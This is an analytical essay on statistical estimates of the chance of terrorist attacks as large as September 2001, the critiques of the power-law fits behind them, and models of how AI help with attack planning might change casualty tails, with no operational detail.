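In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack as large as the one in New York in September 2001 was surprising, given the smaller ones. Their database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They set the threshold for an attack of that size at 2,749 deaths, the database's figure for New York, and removed that attack from the data so it couldn't influence the answer. The next deadliest attack killed about 500 people.

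Their method has four steps.

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data at random, allowing repeats.
2. Find the death toll above which a power law fits this sample best, and fit the power law to the attacks above it.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in this tail kills 2,749 people or more.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results, using their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

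In the original data, the power law fits from about ten deaths upward. The density of attacks with x deaths falls as x^(−2.4), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. Adding up the density over all tolls above x lowers the exponent by 1, so P(X > x) falls as x^(−1.4) and the tail exponent a is 1.4. Attacks that exceed a given toll become about 2.6 times rarer each time that toll doubles.

A short calculation comes close to Clauset and Woodard's result. The database includes 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The chance that one of these kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600, so the chance that at least one of the 994 does is 32%. Their full method gives 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. The stretched exponential and the log-normal, which are also heavy-tailed distributions, fit the data about as well and give 19% and 11%, respectively. A second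 database, with nearly three times as many deadly attacks, gives 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the size of the September 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier.

They also forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021. The middle row assumes that attacks continue at about their 2007 rate.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
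|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

### Where does the tail begin?

The journal published six comments on the article, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging objection is that the answer depends almost entirely on which attacks are included in the fit. Reich and Porter (2013) found this using a more flexible family of curves, which includes both power laws and the exponential.

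| Attacks included | Number of attacks | Estimated chance of an attack the size of September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 8.9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | About zero (90% interval up to 0.2%) |

Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Data on thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms, and they doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to those of September 2001.

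Mohler (2013) makes a similar point about bombings and other attacks with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of one as large as September 2001, but the estimate fell to about 4% when Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths. He also asks whether attacks with knives or guns could ever kill tens of thousands of people, as a power law allows. Schoenberg (2013) notes that a power law with an exponential cut-off sometimes fits the sizes of earthquakes and wildfires better than a pure one. On such a curve, September 2001 might be an outlier.

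Clauset and Woodard answer in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that flexible curves can overfit when only a few dozen attacks remain. They add that the power law is the only candidate with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. The warning about overfitting is reasonable, since 33 attacks are too few to determine the shape of a tail. But 88% of Reich and Porter's 853 attacks killed 50 people or fewer, so a simple curve fitted to all of them mostly describes attacks far smaller than the ones in question.

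Even the wide intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

History may also be a bad guide because the process changes. White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. Anyone relying on past data in 1864 would have expected none in the next forty years, and there were three. Someone extrapolating in 1902 from those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one.

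### Ten times as many options

The following model is an illustration and not a fit to data. Suppose a randomly chosen option kills more than x people with probability S(x). Each attacker compares n independent options, judges them correctly and carries out the deadliest. By the formula for the best of n draws,

P(harm > x) = 1 − (1 − S(x))^n.

When n × S(x) is small, this probability is close to n × S(x). If the options have a power-law tail, the probability of a large attack is therefore roughly proportional to n × x^(−a). Comparing ten times as many options makes large attacks ten times as frequent and leaves the tail exponent unchanged.

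The toll reached with a given probability grows with search much as the expected maximum does. If the tail is a power law, ten times as much search multiplies that toll by 10^(1/a), or about 5.2 when a is 1.4. If the tail is exponential, it adds 2.3 times the average amount by which tolls exceed the minimum.

The table shows the death toll that one attack in a thousand exceeds, or reaches in the last column. Every option kills at least ten people, and the exponential and the uncapped power law both average 35 deaths per option. In the last column, any option that would kill more than 2,000 people is set to exactly 2,000, as if no target held more people.

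| Options compared | Power law, a = 1.4 | Exponential tail | Power law with a ceiling of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,390 | 183 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 37,300 | 298 | 2,000 |

More attacks reach the ceiling when attackers compare more options. In the last column, the share is 0.06% when attackers pick at random, 6% when they compare 100 options and 45% when they compare 1,000.

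The dispute about the tail therefore matters even more for predicting what better search would do than for judging the past. Reich and Porter's fit to attacks with more than 100 deaths is close to an exponential, with tolls averaging 97 deaths above that threshold. On that curve, ten times as much search adds about 220 deaths to the toll at a given probability, while on Clauset and Woodard's curve it multiplies the toll by five.

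The tail can change even if only a few attackers search harder. Suppose one attacker in a thousand compares 1,000 options and picks the deadliest, while the rest pick at random from the power law. Attacks that kill at least 2,749 people become about 1.8 times as frequent, and the attackers who search are responsible for 45% of them, although the typical attack is no deadlier than before.

### Four kinds of capability

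An AI system could help attackers compare more options, find new ones, carry out their plans more reliably or attack more often. Each of these changes would affect the casualty record differently.

| What improves | Effect on deaths per attack | Where it could show in past data |
|---|---|---|
| More options compared | Small attacks become rarer and large ones commoner, with the same tail exponent | The share of attacks that kill many people |
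| New options | The far tail rises, and perhaps the ceiling | Almost nowhere until somebody uses one |
| Better execution | More plans succeed, especially complicated ones | The share of plots that fail, if anyone counts them |
| More attempts | None, but attacks of every size become more frequent | The number of attacks per year |

More attempts and more search can produce the same number of enormous attacks, but they affect small ones differently. The number of deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. In the best-of-n model, comparing twice as many options would have raised this share to about 15%. The growth therefore seems to have come from more attempts without better choices. Better defences could have cancelled out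 better planning, so this isn't proof, but it fits the earlier finding that experienced groups attack more often without becoming deadlier per attack.

The effect of better execution depends on which plans it saves from failure. If every plan is equally likely to fail, and failures kill nobody, better execution changes a record of deadly attacks in the same way as more attempts would. But deadlier plans may need more steps. If each tenfold increase in the planned toll requires five more steps, and attackers' reliability rises from 90% to 95% per step, the chance of completing those five steps rises from 59% to 77%. Relative to the smallest attacks, successful attacks then become 1.3 times as frequent as before for each tenfold increase in toll, which lowers a tail exponent of 1.4 to about 1.28. Unlike more search, better execution can therefore make the tail heavier.

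New options are the hardest to detect in the casualty record. Suppose 1% of options are new and have a tail exponent of 1, the rest keep an exponent of 1.4, and all of them kill at least ten people. Attacks that kill more than 1,000 people then become only 5% more frequent. Among 994 attacks, the expected number rises from 1.6 to 1.7, too small a change to notice. Yet attacks that kill more than a million people become twice as frequent.

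These effects can also combine. An attacker who gains new options will rarely use the most harmful one if they pick at random, but is much more likely to find it if they compare many options.

### One record, several explanations

The casualty record shows what attackers chose and managed to carry out, not everything they could have done. Very different sets of options could have produced the same record. Suppose one attempted attack in a thousand kills more than 1,000 people. The table gives three possible explanations for that rate and, for each, the chance that a new attacker who compares 1,000 options would kill more than 1,000 people.

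| Why such attacks are rare | Options this deadly | Options compared so far | Plans that work | New attacker with the same execution | New attacker whose plans always work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't search | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | All | 63% | 63% |
| Deadly options are scarce | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | All | 10% | 10% |
| Most plans fail | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% | Nearly 100% |

An analyst with only the death tolls can't tell these cases apart, though the new attacker is six times as dangerous in the first as in the second. If the data also included failed plots, the analyst could tell the third case from the other two. Gill (2013), another commenter, points out that terrorism data mostly leave out cancelled and foiled attacks. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities are conditional on past prevention efforts.

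The record is more useful for predicting the effect of a relative improvement. If all plans work and past attackers each compared n options, the deadliest of 10n options has the same distribution as the deadliest of ten attacks drawn at random from the record. An analyst can calculate this without knowing n. But predicting the effect of an AI system that can compare a million plans requires knowing n, because a million could be a million times as many as past attackers considered or only a thousand times as many.

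Attackers may also have searched well for plans that achieve something other than deaths. Gill compares two events from May 2013. Two men killed one soldier on a London street, while coordinated attacks in Iraq killed 449 people. The London killing received far more attention in Western countries. An attacker who ranks plans by Western attention might search thoroughly and choose something like the London attack, which would enter the record as a single death.

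The mix of weapons raises the same difficulty. Clauset and Woodard estimate only a 2% chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed as many people as the September 2001 attacks during their period. They explain that such attacks can be very large, but that their rarity at every size outweighs this. This rarity partly reflects what past attackers wanted and could do. Suppose 99% of attacks are of a type that kills over 1,000 people once in 10,000 attacks, and 1% are of a type that does so once in 100. If the more dangerous type's share grows to 10%, attacks that kill over 1,000 people become more than five times as frequent, though neither type has become deadlier.

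### How much does AI help so far?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on whether AI improves novices' practical laboratory skills. In this randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

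A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further before they failed. But only nine participants completed the core tasks, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Experts and practised forecasters had overestimated both the success rates and the benefit, predicting that 27% would succeed with the models and 12% without.

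The result is somewhat reassuring about execution by beginners in mid-2025. It is little evidence about search, because Hong and colleagues chose the tasks, so participants did not have to decide what was worth attempting. Beginners may also miss a model's errors more often than experts would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them are likely to improve.

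Terrorism researchers disagree about what such help would change. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but find limited evidence that it makes attacks much more effective. In their view, attackers prefer methods that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, and rarely experiment at the frontier of knowledge. They also point out that, despite years of warnings about cyberterrorism, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

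In contrast, Ryan Brobst's opinion article in Breaking Defense, *Overlooking the obvious*, argues that many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI could make attacks with guns and bombs much deadlier. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics.

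These pairs are weak evidence for the effect of better search. Brobst chose them knowing the tolls, and the attackers also differed in numbers and organisation. If search alone explained the gaps, then under the power-law model the Oklahoma City bomber would have had to compare about 140 times as many options as the Boston bombers, and the Paris attackers about 23 times as many as the San Bernardino attackers. Execution and means probably explain most of the gaps, and AI may help with some of those too.

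Byman and Subrahmanian take a position between these two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the think tank CSIS. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to overcome their stress, inexperience or lack of organisation, and they say it will help the police too. They worry more about cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake, because such people have no supporters to alienate.

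Much of the disagreement is about what has limited attackers so far. If they use simple methods because these serve their aims, a better planner would often recommend the same methods, but if they use them because they can't plan or build more lethal ones, AI could make attacks much deadlier. The small number of AI-assisted attacks to date doesn't settle this, since most of the evidence comes from attackers who had weaker models or none.

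Even modest help could matter if it reached all attackers. In Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario, if attacks of every size became 20% more frequent, the ten-year power-law forecast would rise from 46% to about 52%, unless defenders also improved.

Some of these changes would show up in the record much sooner than others. From 1968 to 2007, about eight attacks per decade killed more than 100 people, not counting September 2001. If all attackers compared twice as many options and attacked as often as before, we would expect about sixteen per decade, and a decade of data would probably be enough to notice the increase. If AI instead gave a few attackers access to new and far deadlier options, the number of attacks with more than 100 deaths might hardly change until one of them used such an option.
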